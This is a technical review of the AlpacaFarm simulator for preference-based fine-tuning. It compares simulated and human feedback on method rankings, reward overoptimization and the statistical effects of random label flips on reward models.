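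The Alternative Annotator Test also requires the same people to label every item, which is often not the case in crowdsourced datasets. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing panels of labels. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. It then measures how much the replacement changes agreement among the three labels, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The default rule allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. In MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model responses, human agreement was 0.28. Disagreement was therefore 0.72 and may grow by about 0.07, so agreement may fall to about 0.21. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than the allowed amount in at least 95% of the resamples.

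Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Human agreement was below 0.2 on most of the datasets of preferences between generated outputs. They advise against relying on the test when agreement is this low, because there is little shared judgment for a model to preserve. In their simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

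In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model's label raised agreement. Omar and colleagues count this in the model's favor when the aim is a single good label. For studies of disagreement, they also offer a stricter version in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. That version is better suited to validating a simulator, though they evaluated it only on artificial data. They also suggest testing demographic groups separately. On a dataset about conversation safety, four models passed when all groups were pooled, but only one of them passed in each of the 13 groups.

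Neither test involves training a model on the labels. AltRA-Test replaces one label in three, whereas AlpacaFarm replaces them all, so errors that two human labels would outvote in the test enter the reward model's training data. Both tests use one model label per item, so they cannot show whether the model's labels vary between attempts as a person's would. They also count errors without measuring whether the errors follow a pattern, so an annotator that errs at random and one whose errors favor longer responses can get similar results. Both tests score a fixed set of responses, while PPO and best-of-n favor responses that the reward model scores highly, which may include some unlike any the annotators compared.

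## Whether rankings of training methods carry over to human feedback

Researchers mainly use a simulator to choose between training methods. The most direct check is to rank the methods twice, once using simulated labels and once using human labels, and compare the rankings. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaFarm and reported a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation covers ten systems, but only four of them learned from the preference labels being compared.

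### Running each method twice

In the simulated run, each method learns from the noisy pool's labels, and the evaluation pool scores the finished model. In the human run, crowdworkers provide the training labels and score the finished model. Both runs use the same SFT model, instructions and reference model (Davinci003). Dubois and colleagues would count the simulator as a success if the two rankings correlated well, even if the win rates differed.

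The human run was smaller. Its training labels were a one-time cost of $3,000, and scoring each finished model cost another $242. Dubois and colleagues left out Quark and binary reward conditioning, which had done badly during development. Quark repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-reward responses. Binary reward conditioning trains on both responses in a pair, each marked as preferred or not, and then asks the model for the preferred kind. For the methods they included, they searched for good settings within ranges that had worked in simulation. The experiment could therefore show that a method that did well in simulation fails with people, but it was unlikely to find one that works with people despite doing badly in simulation.

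The abstract mentions eleven models, but only ten have both scores:

| System | Learned from the experiment's preference labels | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 79.0% | 69.8% | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | no | 61.4% | 52.9% | 2 | 3 |
| PPO | yes | 46.8% | 55.1% | 3 | 2 |
| Best-of-1024 | yes | 45.0% | 50.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Expert iteration | yes | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5 | 5 |
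| SFT 52k | no | 39.2% | 40.7% | 6 | 7 |
| SFT 10k | no | 36.7% | 44.3% | 7 | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | yes | 36.6% | 37.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Davinci001 | no | 24.4% | 32.5% | 9 | 9 |
| LLaMA 7B | no | 11.3% | 6.5% | 10 | 10 |

SFT 10k is the starting point for all the preference-based methods, and SFT 52k is the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Binary FeedME fine-tunes SFT 10k further on only the preferred response from each pair. Davinci001 is an early OpenAI model, and LLaMA 7B is the base model, with no instruction tuning.

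### What goes into the 0.98

The Spearman rank correlation starts from $d$, the difference between a system's two ranks. PPO and ChatGPT swap second and third place, and the two SFT models swap sixth and seventh, so $d$ is 1 for four systems and 0 for the other six. The squared differences add up to 4. For $n = 10$ systems,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.98$$

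Four of the ten systems were ready-made: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B. Their training was the same in both runs, so their scores differ only because different annotators judged them. They also vary widely in quality. Almost any judge would place GPT-4 above a raw language model, and easy comparisons like this raise the correlation. If people had reversed the simulated order of PPO, best-of-1024 and expert iteration, and every other system had kept its simulated rank, the correlation would still have been 0.95.

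Without the ready-made systems, one swap remains among six models, and the squared differences add up to 2:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94$$

Dubois and colleagues also give this number, in a figure caption. But two of the six are the SFT models, which use no preference labels, so for them too only the scoring changed.

The remaining four methods, PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME, finished in the same order in both runs. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match one time in 24. This is evidence that the ranking carries over, but it is much weaker than a correlation of 0.98 suggests, and all of it comes from one base model and one small group of workers.

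The simulator was less accurate about how the models compare with Davinci003. In simulation, every model built on LLaMA lost to Davinci003 more often than it won. When people judged the responses, PPO won 55.1% of its comparisons and best-of-1024 won about half. Davinci003 would by definition win half its comparisons with itself, so we can add it to the table as an eleventh system at 50%. It ranks third in simulation and fifth with human judges, and the correlation for all eleven systems falls to 0.95. This may be partly because the annotators running on Davinci003 favor its responses.

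### How much each method gained

A researcher usually wants to know whether a method is worth using at all, which depends on how much it improves on the SFT model. Subtracting SFT 10k's win rate from each method's gives the gain in percentage points:

| Method | Gain in simulation | Gain with people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
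| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

Most of the win rates have a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, each gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

PPO's gain was almost the same with simulated and human feedback. Expert iteration's simulated gain was a little over twice the standard error, which would encourage many researchers to adopt it, but its gain with human feedback was too small to distinguish from zero. The choice affects training time, because expert iteration needed about four hours of sampling on a machine with eight GPUs before fine-tuning could begin, whereas PPO reached its best performance in under two hours. Binary FeedME showed no clear harm in simulation, but crowdworkers judged that it made the model clearly worse.

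All four human gains are measured from the same baseline, the 44.3% that people gave SFT 10k. If that score was three points too high by chance, every human gain in the table is three points too low. Expert iteration's gain would then be +4.4, close to its simulated value, but PPO's would be +13.8 and no longer match its simulated value. The differences between methods don't depend on the baseline. PPO finished 10.2 points ahead of binary FeedME in simulation and 17.2 points ahead with people, so the choice of method seems to have mattered more with human feedback.

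The order of the top two methods is also less certain than it looks in the ranking. PPO led best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points in simulation, less than one standard error of the difference, so a new sample of instructions could easily have reversed their order. With human feedback, the lead was 4.4 points. PPO's lead also depended on the noise in the labels, since best-of-1024 came out well ahead when the single GPT-4 annotator supplied both the training labels and the scores.

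Direct preference optimization (DPO) tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation, but it has no human score. DPO trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in place of the reward score, so training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

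In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on five preference datasets and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, by 0.1 and 1.2 points on two labeled by people and by 0.3 and 1.2 points on two synthetic ones. The source of the labels therefore did not change which method did better. But the datasets also differed in their instructions and responses, and the benchmarks measured skills such as mathematics and coding as well as the quality of ordinary answers, so these results are only a loose substitute for running DPO on AlpacaFarm's human labels.

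### The two reversals

The smaller reversal may be due to chance. People preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k by 3.6 points and the simulated annotators preferred SFT 52k by 2.5, but neither gap is much larger than its standard error. Length doesn't explain the human result, because people usually preferred longer responses and SFT 52k's were longer on average (383 characters to 278).

PPO trailed ChatGPT by 14.6 points in simulation but led it by 2.2 points with human feedback. That lead is within the margin of error, but the 16.8-point change in the gap between simulation and human feedback is nearly five times its standard error.

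Dubois and colleagues attribute the result to a length limit. They had asked ChatGPT for responses under 1,000 characters so that the comparisons would fit in the simulated annotators' prompts. Its responses averaged 333 characters, while responses from PPO trained on human labels averaged 683 after 40 training steps. Without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons with Davinci003 in a related automatic evaluation, and PPO won 44%.

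The limit probably hurt ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why people and simulated annotators disagreed, because both groups judged ChatGPT under the same limit and preferred the longer response about equally often.

When people scored the PPO model trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, about ten points behind ChatGPT. Changing the judges therefore accounts for roughly five of the 16.8 points, and changing the training labels accounts for the other twelve. The simulated annotators' preference for their own model's responses could explain some of the five, since nine of the 13 run on GPT-4 or ChatGPT. The twelve must come from something PPO learned from human labels but not from simulated ones. It was probably not just length, because the PPO models trained on simulated labels also wrote long responses, averaging 637 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80.

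If the same workers labeled the training pairs and scored the finished models, PPO may have learned their particular tastes, which would have given it an advantage over ChatGPT. A high win rate also does not guarantee accuracy, because a hurried worker could easily miss a factual error. For example, when asked who made Berlin, the PPO model trained on human labels wrote a confident paragraph that described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor, when he was chancellor of Germany.

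Dubois and colleagues say that neither reversal is a major mistake, because they would not expect SFT 52k to be much worse than SFT 10k, or a 7-billion-parameter model to be much better than ChatGPT. Both expectations are reasonable, but the experiment was meant to test the simulator against human judgments, and setting those judgments aside when they look implausible makes the test easier to pass. The reversal involving PPO matters most to anyone comparing a newly trained model with an existing product, rather than ranking training methods.

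### A setting that did not carry over

PPO needed different settings in the two runs. Dubois and colleagues tuned $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, and settled on 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the tenfold difference in the best penalty coefficient partly to the scale of the reward models' scores. The label flips may be one reason the scales differ, because they cap any response's chance of winning at 75%. The largest gap that a reward model should learn between two responses is therefore $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points. Human labels have no such ceiling. If reward differences are smaller in simulation, a given penalty restrains the model more, so a smaller coefficient is enough. This may not account for the full factor of ten, and Dubois and colleagues note that the best value also depends on when training stops.

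Someone who copied both the winning method and its settings from the simulator would have trained on human labels with a tenth of the penalty that works best for them. The rankings in AlpacaFarm compare methods after tuning, and part of that tuning used human labels. Having people score models trained with five different values of the penalty coefficient would cost $1,210. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend using the simulator to choose between methods, but warn that the best settings can differ with human feedback.

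### Whether the test instructions resemble real use

A ranking could match human judgments on the test instructions but change on the questions that people ask in practice. AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions came from public test sets, so Dubois and colleagues compared them with queries that users had typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model. They picked 200 queries by hand, leaving out any that contained personal information, were toxic or unsafe, or asked about the chatbot itself. The evaluation pool then scored the same systems on both sets of instructions. For the preference-based methods, these systems were the versions trained in simulation.

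The two sets of win rates were closely related, with a linear fit explaining 97% of the variance ($r^2$ = 0.97). As with the main result, a high value is easy to reach because the systems range so widely, from LLaMA 7B to GPT-4. The published version of the paper adds a rank correlation of 0.90. For eleven systems, that implies squared rank differences that sum to about 22, compared with 4 in the main experiment. Changing only the instructions therefore disturbed the order more than replacing simulated annotators with people did.

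Some of this is probably sampling error, because a win rate based on 200 instructions has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. This is still a reason not to rely much on the order of methods with similar win rates. Simulated annotators also produced both sets of scores, so the check supports the choice of instructions but provides no evidence that people would agree with the scores.

### Weak supervisors and hurried people

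In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) reversed AlpacaFarm's assumption that the annotator is more capable than the model in training. To study what happens when people have to supervise tasks that are too hard for them, they used small language models to imitate such people. A 2-billion-parameter model supervised models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model supervised one of 70 billion. The small models wrote the example responses for supervised fine-tuning and chose between pairs of responses. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them for both jobs, whereas AlpacaFarm prompted its annotators.

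The study compared DPO with a method of its own called iterative label refinement, which uses comparisons to improve the example responses:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new responses to the instructions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new response with the existing one.
4. Replace some of the examples that lost, up to 15% of the dataset in each round.
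5. Fine-tune the original base model again on the revised examples.

With small models as supervisors, DPO gave little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, database queries and instruction following, and sometimes made the model worse. Label refinement improved the model on all three. In the mathematics test with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth under DPO, but rose from 36.5% to 37.9% under label refinement. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO overoptimized the unreliable comparisons when $\beta$ was small. A large $\beta$ prevented this but also kept the model from unlearning the mistakes in its examples. When they replaced the small model's choices with correct ones, DPO worked well.

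They then repeated the comparison on an instruction-following task. Human workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example responses and up to a minute to judge each pair, a pace similar to that of AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. Label refinement again beat DPO, but this time DPO with a small $\beta$ improved the model quickly before leveling off.

The better method was the same with both kinds of supervisor, although with only two methods that would happen by chance half the time. The simulation underestimated DPO's performance. Ye and colleagues note that the human results most resembled a different simulated condition, in which the examples were unreliable but the comparisons were correct. They conclude that people in a hurry could still compare these responses fairly well. A researcher would have needed to know this in advance to choose the right simulation. GPT-4o scored the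 models in the human study, so the experiment tests whether a ranking stays the same when the training labels change, but not whether human judges would agree with it.

### Partial repeats with newer models

Several later studies cover parts of AlpacaFarm's design. Asghari and colleagues ran only the simulated half, ranking four ways of collecting labels and updating the model.

Other studies compare simulated and human scoring of the same finished models, as AlpacaFarm did with its four ready-made systems. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that people and an automatic judge preferred the same model in all six comparisons between preference-trained models, with 250 human judgments in each. Some of those comparisons were easy because one baseline was trained on random labels. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found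 that simulated users reproduced the human ranking of four models in one condition but swapped the top two in another.

Agreement was lower in *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses conversations with a simulated user to rank chat models on how well they help people manage their emotions. The rankings from two simulators, built on models from different companies, correlated at 0.93 with each other but at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking based on human comparisons. Checking one simulator against the other would therefore have overstated how well either matched human judgment. Each simulator gave a higher score to the model it was built on. People's top two models were in the middle of the simulated rankings, and people seemed to pay more attention to how a model positioned itself in the conversation.

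## Whether the simulator reproduces the overoptimization seen with human labels

A ranking compares training methods at one chosen setting each, but a researcher also has to decide how far to take a method, such as how many PPO steps to run or how many responses to draw in best-of-n. A simulator helps with that decision only if quality starts to fall at about the same point as it would with human labels. Dubois and colleagues checked this for PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration by increasing the amount of optimization and plotting each model's win rate against its average reward-model score. AlpacaFarm's noisy pool reproduced the rise and fall they saw with human labels. However, they had picked the pool's flip rate because it produced a fall, and the PPO models behind the similar curves behaved differently.

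### Three sets of curves

Dubois and colleagues ran the comparison three times, changing who supplied the training labels and who judged the finished models:

| Training labels | Judge | PPO | Best-of-n | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | rises, then falls (40, 80 and 200 steps) | rises, then falls (n = 4, 16 and 128) | levels off (n = 4, 16 and 128) |
| Noisy pool | Evaluation pool | rises, then falls (20 to 200 steps) | rises, then falls (n = 1 to 1,024) | levels off (n = 4 to 128) |
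| Single GPT-4 annotator | Single GPT-4 annotator | keeps rising | keeps rising (up to n = 1,024) | keeps rising |

PPO reached its highest win rate after 40 to 80 steps, both with human labels and with labels from the noisy pool. Each step uses 512 responses, so 40 steps are about one pass through the 20,000 unlabeled instructions. The full schedule was ten passes, or 390 steps, which is far past the peak. Best-of-n did best at around n = 16.

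With the single GPT-4 annotator, best-of-1,024 beat PPO by a wide margin, the reverse of the human result. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have chosen best-of-1,024, which draws 1,024 responses to answer each question, over PPO, which draws one, and would have expected further gains from drawing even more. If win rates never fall, the method that uses the most computation tends to win. In slides for an October 2023 talk, Dubois and colleagues were slightly more cautious than in the paper, describing the GPT-4 curves as showing "little to no" overfitting.

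The order found with human labels agrees with earlier work on gold reward models. Gao and colleagues also plotted true quality against the reward model's score and found that best-of-n and PPO followed similar curves, but PPO reached a higher peak.

The human curves are too coarse to show exactly where quality peaks. Each method has only three points, and having people score even those nine models cost about $2,200. If best-of-16 beats both best-of-4 and best-of-128, the true peak could be anywhere between 4 and 128 samples, or between 0.6 and 3.9 in KL divergence from the SFT model. Each win rate also has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a drop of two or three percentage points between neighboring settings could be chance. The reward scores can't locate the peak more precisely, because each set of labels produced its own reward model with its own scale.

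The published human scores for best-of-n are also puzzling. Dubois and colleagues report 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1,024, so drawing 64 times as many responses made almost no difference. If quality had peaked at n = 16 and then followed the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, best-of-1,024 would have lost nearly two-thirds of its gain over the SFT model and scored about 47%, though win rates don't necessarily follow that formula closely. The two scores might also come from the same model, since Dubois and colleagues give output lengths for human-trained best-of-n only up to n = 128.

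### Label flips produce most of the decline

To separate the effect of mixing 13 annotators from that of the label flips, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on four kinds of label and ran best-of-n with each, from n = 1 to n = 1,024:

| Training labels | Judge | Win rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 annotator | Single GPT-4 annotator | keeps rising |
| Single GPT-4 annotator with 25% flips | Single GPT-4 annotator | seems to rise, then fall |
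| Evaluation pool | Evaluation pool | keeps rising |
| Noisy pool | Evaluation pool | rises, then falls most clearly |

Random label flips account for most of the effect. Mixing 13 annotators, the most elaborate part of the simulator, strengthened the decline when the labels also contained flips but did not produce one without them. A single GPT-4 prompt with random flips might therefore have reproduced the effect nearly as well.

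Overoptimization can also occur without label flips. Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels from their gold reward model, and quality still fell under both best-of-n and PPO. Their reward models were smaller than AlpacaFarm's, which makes overoptimization worse, and they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. The AlpacaFarm curves that were still rising at n = 1,024 might have fallen at larger n.

Coste and colleagues also had trouble finding a decline without flipping labels. Their gold model was AlpacaFarm's own 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, and it judged every response whether or not they had flipped any training labels. With best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts, and still found overoptimization hard to observe unless they flipped 25% of the labels. Flipping labels therefore seems to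 make the peak occur at a smaller n, within the range that researchers have the compute to test.

### A flip rate chosen for its result

Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% with best-of-n. Win rates eventually fell only at 25% and 35%, and overoptimization generally became stronger as the flip rate increased. They chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced a decline, so the match between the noisy pool and people is partly a result of tuning. The decline in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that it resembles human labeling.

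The choice of flip rate also depended on how many samples they used for best-of-n. With 10,000 samples instead of 1,024, a flip rate of 17.5% might also have produced a decline, and they would then have picked that lower rate.

Chance may also have affected the choice, since the sweep shows only one reward model for each rate. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on identical labels, varying only the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. Some of these models led to overoptimization, but the one with the worst validation loss did not, so performance on held-out labels did not predict overoptimization. A difference between single runs at 17.5% and 25% could therefore be due to the seeds.

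Some of the agreement with human labels did not follow directly from this tuning. The sweep used only best-of-n, but at the chosen rate PPO also declined, after peaking in the same 40-to-80-step range as with human labels. Expert iteration leveled off with both simulated and human labels. The result for the single GPT-4 annotator is also informative, because nobody adjusted that annotator to prevent a decline.

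A stronger test would keep the flip rate at 25% and try to predict the peak in a new experiment with human labels. Dubois and colleagues did not run this test. The gold-model experiments suggest it would be more demanding if the new experiment changed the size of the reward model or the number of labels. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more labels both reduced overoptimization, while increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak. So a flip rate tuned on 10,000 labels could be wrong for an experiment with 100,000, even if the same people supplied both sets of labels.

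### Variance does not explain the difference

Dubois and colleagues suggest that human labels cause overoptimization partly because they vary so much, which makes the reward model less accurate. As evidence, they compare the annotators' variance. The table adds estimates for two other kinds of label from their best-of-n experiments:

| Training labels | Variance | Does the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|
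| Single GPT-4 annotator | 0.10 | no |
| Evaluation pool | 0.26 | no |
| People | 0.35 | yes |
| Single GPT-4 annotator with 25% flips | 0.36–0.38 (estimate) | apparently |
| Evaluation pool with 17.5% flips | 0.37–0.39 (estimate) | no |
| Noisy pool | 0.43 | yes |

The evaluation pool and the noisy pool are about equally close to the human figure, but only the noisy pool shows a decline, so closeness can't explain why the simulator reproduces overoptimization. The four measured values still fit a simpler explanation, that overoptimization begins once variance passes some threshold between 0.26 and 0.35.

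The flip-rate sweep is also evidence against a threshold. With 17.5% flips, the pool's labels were probably more variable than human labels, but best-of-n did not decline. GPT-4's labels with 25% flips had about the same variance and apparently produced a decline, though with a different judge. The variance estimates are ranges because they depend on whether disagreement is spread evenly across the pairs or concentrated in some of them. For the noisy pool, the same method gives 0.42 to 0.43, in line with the measured value.

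Overoptimization in the simulator seems to be more closely related to the flip rate than to the total variance. This may be because variance counts every kind of inconsistency alike. For example, the bias toward the first response adds most to the variance on pairs where the annotator has no strong preference, whereas a random flip is just as likely on a pair where one response is obviously better.

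Matching the human variance, which takes a flip rate of roughly 11% to 15%, would probably not have produced overoptimization in AlpacaFarm. Human variability could still be harmful, and human labels may also have some other property, such as errors that follow a pattern, that causes the decline at a lower variance.

### The judge changes along with the labels

The three-way comparison changes both the training labels and the judge. When win rates keep rising with GPT-4 as both labeler and judge, its labels may have produced a reward model that is harder to exploit. Alternatively, best-of-n and PPO may have exploited the reward model just as much, but in ways that GPT-4's judgments also favor.

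Suppose GPT-4 overrates responses with a confident tone. A reward model trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and best-of-n will pick increasingly confident responses as n grows. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate keeps rising. People might prefer the added confidence at first, then turn against it as the responses contain more confident mistakes. The same responses would then show overoptimization when people judge them but not when GPT-4 does. This discrepancy requires the judge to share a bias with the training labels, since random inconsistency would not produce it.

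The experiment with four kinds of label uses the same judge with and without flips, so the decline that appears with flips must come from the training labels. Coste and colleagues' experiment, which uses a fixed gold model, supports the same conclusion. But neither experiment shows how people would judge responses heavily optimized against GPT-4's labels.

Dubois and colleagues report a human score for only one model trained on GPT-4's labels, a PPO model after 30 steps. PPO with human labels peaked later, at 40 to 80 steps, so this score does not show what happens after further training. At their prices, human scores for GPT-4-trained best-of-n at n = 4, 16, 128 and 1,024 would have cost $968. Without such scores, the GPT-4 curves show only that performance does not decline when GPT-4 is the judge.

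The single GPT-4 annotator is misleading for predicting an experiment with human labels and human judges, whichever explanation is right, but the remedy depends on the explanation. If GPT-4's labels are too consistent, flipping some of them makes sense. If the judge shares the labels' biases, it is better to have people score some of the heavily optimized models.

### PPO's responses changed in opposite directions

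Models that fail in different ways can produce similar curves. One way to check for this is to compare the models' average response lengths, which Dubois and colleagues list in the paper's appendix. For comparison, the SFT model's responses average 278 characters.

| Method | Trained on human labels | Trained on the noisy pool's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
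| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| Expert iteration, n = 4 | 422 | 407 |
| Expert iteration, n = 16 | 458 | 458 |
| Expert iteration, n = 128 | 525 | 528 |
| PPO, 20 steps | not reported | 638 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | not reported |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | not reported |

For best-of-n and expert iteration, the lengths differ by less than 4%. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because best-of-n can only return responses generated by the SFT model, and both reward models scored the same kinds of candidates. If both score longer responses higher, the selected responses will be similar in length.

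PPO changes the model itself, so its responses can move much further from the SFT model's. With human labels, responses shrank from 683 characters after 40 steps to 496 after 200, but with the noisy pool's labels they grew from 638 after 20 steps to 863 after 80. The two sets of measurements share only the 80-step point, where responses were 38% longer with the noisy pool's labels.

The simulator-trained model shows the more familiar pattern. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized models write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Coste and colleagues found the same when they ran PPO against a single reward model. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, one of their models named the right airport and then repeatedly said that it was a major hub. They concluded that the reward model had learned to favor length regardless of content. Their gold model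 was trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels, so the crowdworkers' preferences alone probably don't explain why the human-trained PPO model showed the opposite pattern.

The KL penalty may be part of the reason, because its coefficient was ten times as large with human labels. The stronger penalty could have pulled the human-trained model back toward the short responses of the SFT model. But that penalty applied from the first step, and responses had more than doubled in length by step 40. Because the coefficients differ, 80 steps of PPO may also represent different amounts of optimization in the two runs. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it has no penalty.

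The last reported response length for the simulator-trained model is from step 80, so its responses might have become shorter after that. But based on the available data, a researcher using the simulator would see responses get longer as PPO overoptimized, and might penalize length to prevent the drop in win rate. With human labels, that penalty could make the drop worse, because responses were already getting shorter as the win rate fell and the crowdworkers usually preferred longer ones.

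## Why random label flips change what a reward model learns

AlpacaFarm's label flips favor neither response in a pair and don't change the expected ranking of finished models, but they affect training much more. At a flip rate of 25%, 10,000 labels hold about as much information as 2,500 unflipped ones, and the reward model is more likely to misjudge whether some rare feature makes a response better or worse. Average accuracy shows little of this damage, because an ordinary test set seldom contains the responses that best-of-n and PPO select.

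### What flips do to a preference

AlpacaFarm's formula for 25% flips extends to any flip rate $e$. If annotators prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, the probability $q$ that the final label favors A is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from each side gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random label flips move every preference probability toward 50% by the same proportion. When 25% of labels are flipped, each probability ends up half as far from 50%, so 80% becomes 65% and 20% becomes 35%. As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the more popular response stays more popular. Win rates are averages of these probabilities, so the expected ranking of models also stays the same.

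A reward model has to learn the size of the gap between two responses' scores as well as their order. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and flips compress large gaps much more than small ones. An 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points before flips and 0.62 after. For a 95% preference the gap falls from 2.94 to 0.97, and for a 99% preference from 4.60 to 1.07. The gaps for the 95% and 99% preferences therefore differ by 1.65 points before flips but only 0.10 after. As a result, flipped labels give the model little information about the difference between a good response and an excellent one, which best-of-n depends on when n is large.

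After uniform flips, the labels also no longer follow the formula that the reward model assumes. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 6, 3 and 0. With 25% of labels flipped, the labels for A against B and for B against C each imply a gap of 0.98, which would put A 1.95 above C. But the labels for A against C imply a gap of only 1.09. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, however many labels the model is trained on.

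### What the flips cost in training

Flipping 25% of labels at random has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin tosses, so a training set of 10,000 labels contains about 5,000 genuine ones. Training on only the genuine labels would preserve half of the information, but there is no way to identify them, and the noise from the coin tosses halves what is left, to a quarter of the original.

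The exact figure comes from Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of observations can pin down an unknown quantity. One unflipped label carries $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ units of information about $p$, and one label after flips carries $(1-2e)^2/\big(q(1-q)\big)$. The share that survives is

$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

When $p$ is close to 50%, so is $q$, and the share is simply $(1-2e)^2$, or one quarter at a flip rate of 25%. Clearer preferences lose more:

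| True preference | After 25% flips | Information kept per label | Unflipped labels that 10,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2,500 |
| 80% | 65% | 18% | about 1,760 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 6% | about 600 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 1.3% | about 130 |

If 95% of annotators prefer one response, a single unflipped label identifies the favorite 95% of the time. When 25% of labels are flipped at random, it takes a majority vote of 11 labels to identify the favorite about as reliably.

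These equivalent label counts are only a guide to how a reward model will perform. AlpacaFarm labels each pair once, so 10,000 labels with random flips cover 10,000 instructions, while 2,500 labels without flips would cover only 2,500, and covering more instructions has some value of its own.

The smaller score gaps also change the effect of the KL penalty. The policy that best trades reward against a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

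$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the ratio of reward to the penalty coefficient $\beta$ matters here, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. At a 25% flip rate, when up to 95% of labelers prefer the same response, the score gap shrinks to between a third and a half of its original size. A developer would have to cut $\beta$ by a factor of two or three to compensate, which is much less than the tenfold difference between AlpacaFarm's best coefficients for human and simulated labels. For flips alone to shrink gaps tenfold, the original gaps would have to be about 11 points, which would require almost unanimous preferences. The crowdworkers agreed far less than that, so most of the tenfold difference probably has another cause.

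### Why average accuracy holds up

Label flips may matter more than experiments on public datasets first suggest. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets and reversed a growing share of the labels. They describe performance as unaffected until they had flipped 30% to 40% of them.

With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. These percentages make the loss look small because guessing at random would already get half of the pairs right. A reward model with a peak accuracy of 70% would fall to 67% if it kept 95.4% of that peak, and to 55%, not far above chance, if it kept 78.9%.

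As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward model's predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as the formula implies. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average difference between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true, so the model's confidence became more realistic, presumably because it had been too confident before. This is a weak reason to flip labels because, as Shen and colleagues note, a predictor can reach a calibration error of zero by always giving the average, which would make it useless for choosing between responses.

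Accuracy is robust to random flips because it depends only on which response in a pair gets the higher score, and flips don't change that order as long as enough information remains to learn it. When preferences are split almost evenly, 100,000 labels carry as much information as 36,000 clean labels at a 20% flip rate, 16,000 at 30%, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. Reward models often gain little from the later part of a dataset, so low flip rates reduce accuracy only slightly in those cases. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 10% to 25% of the data was enough to reach more than 95% of the final accuracy.

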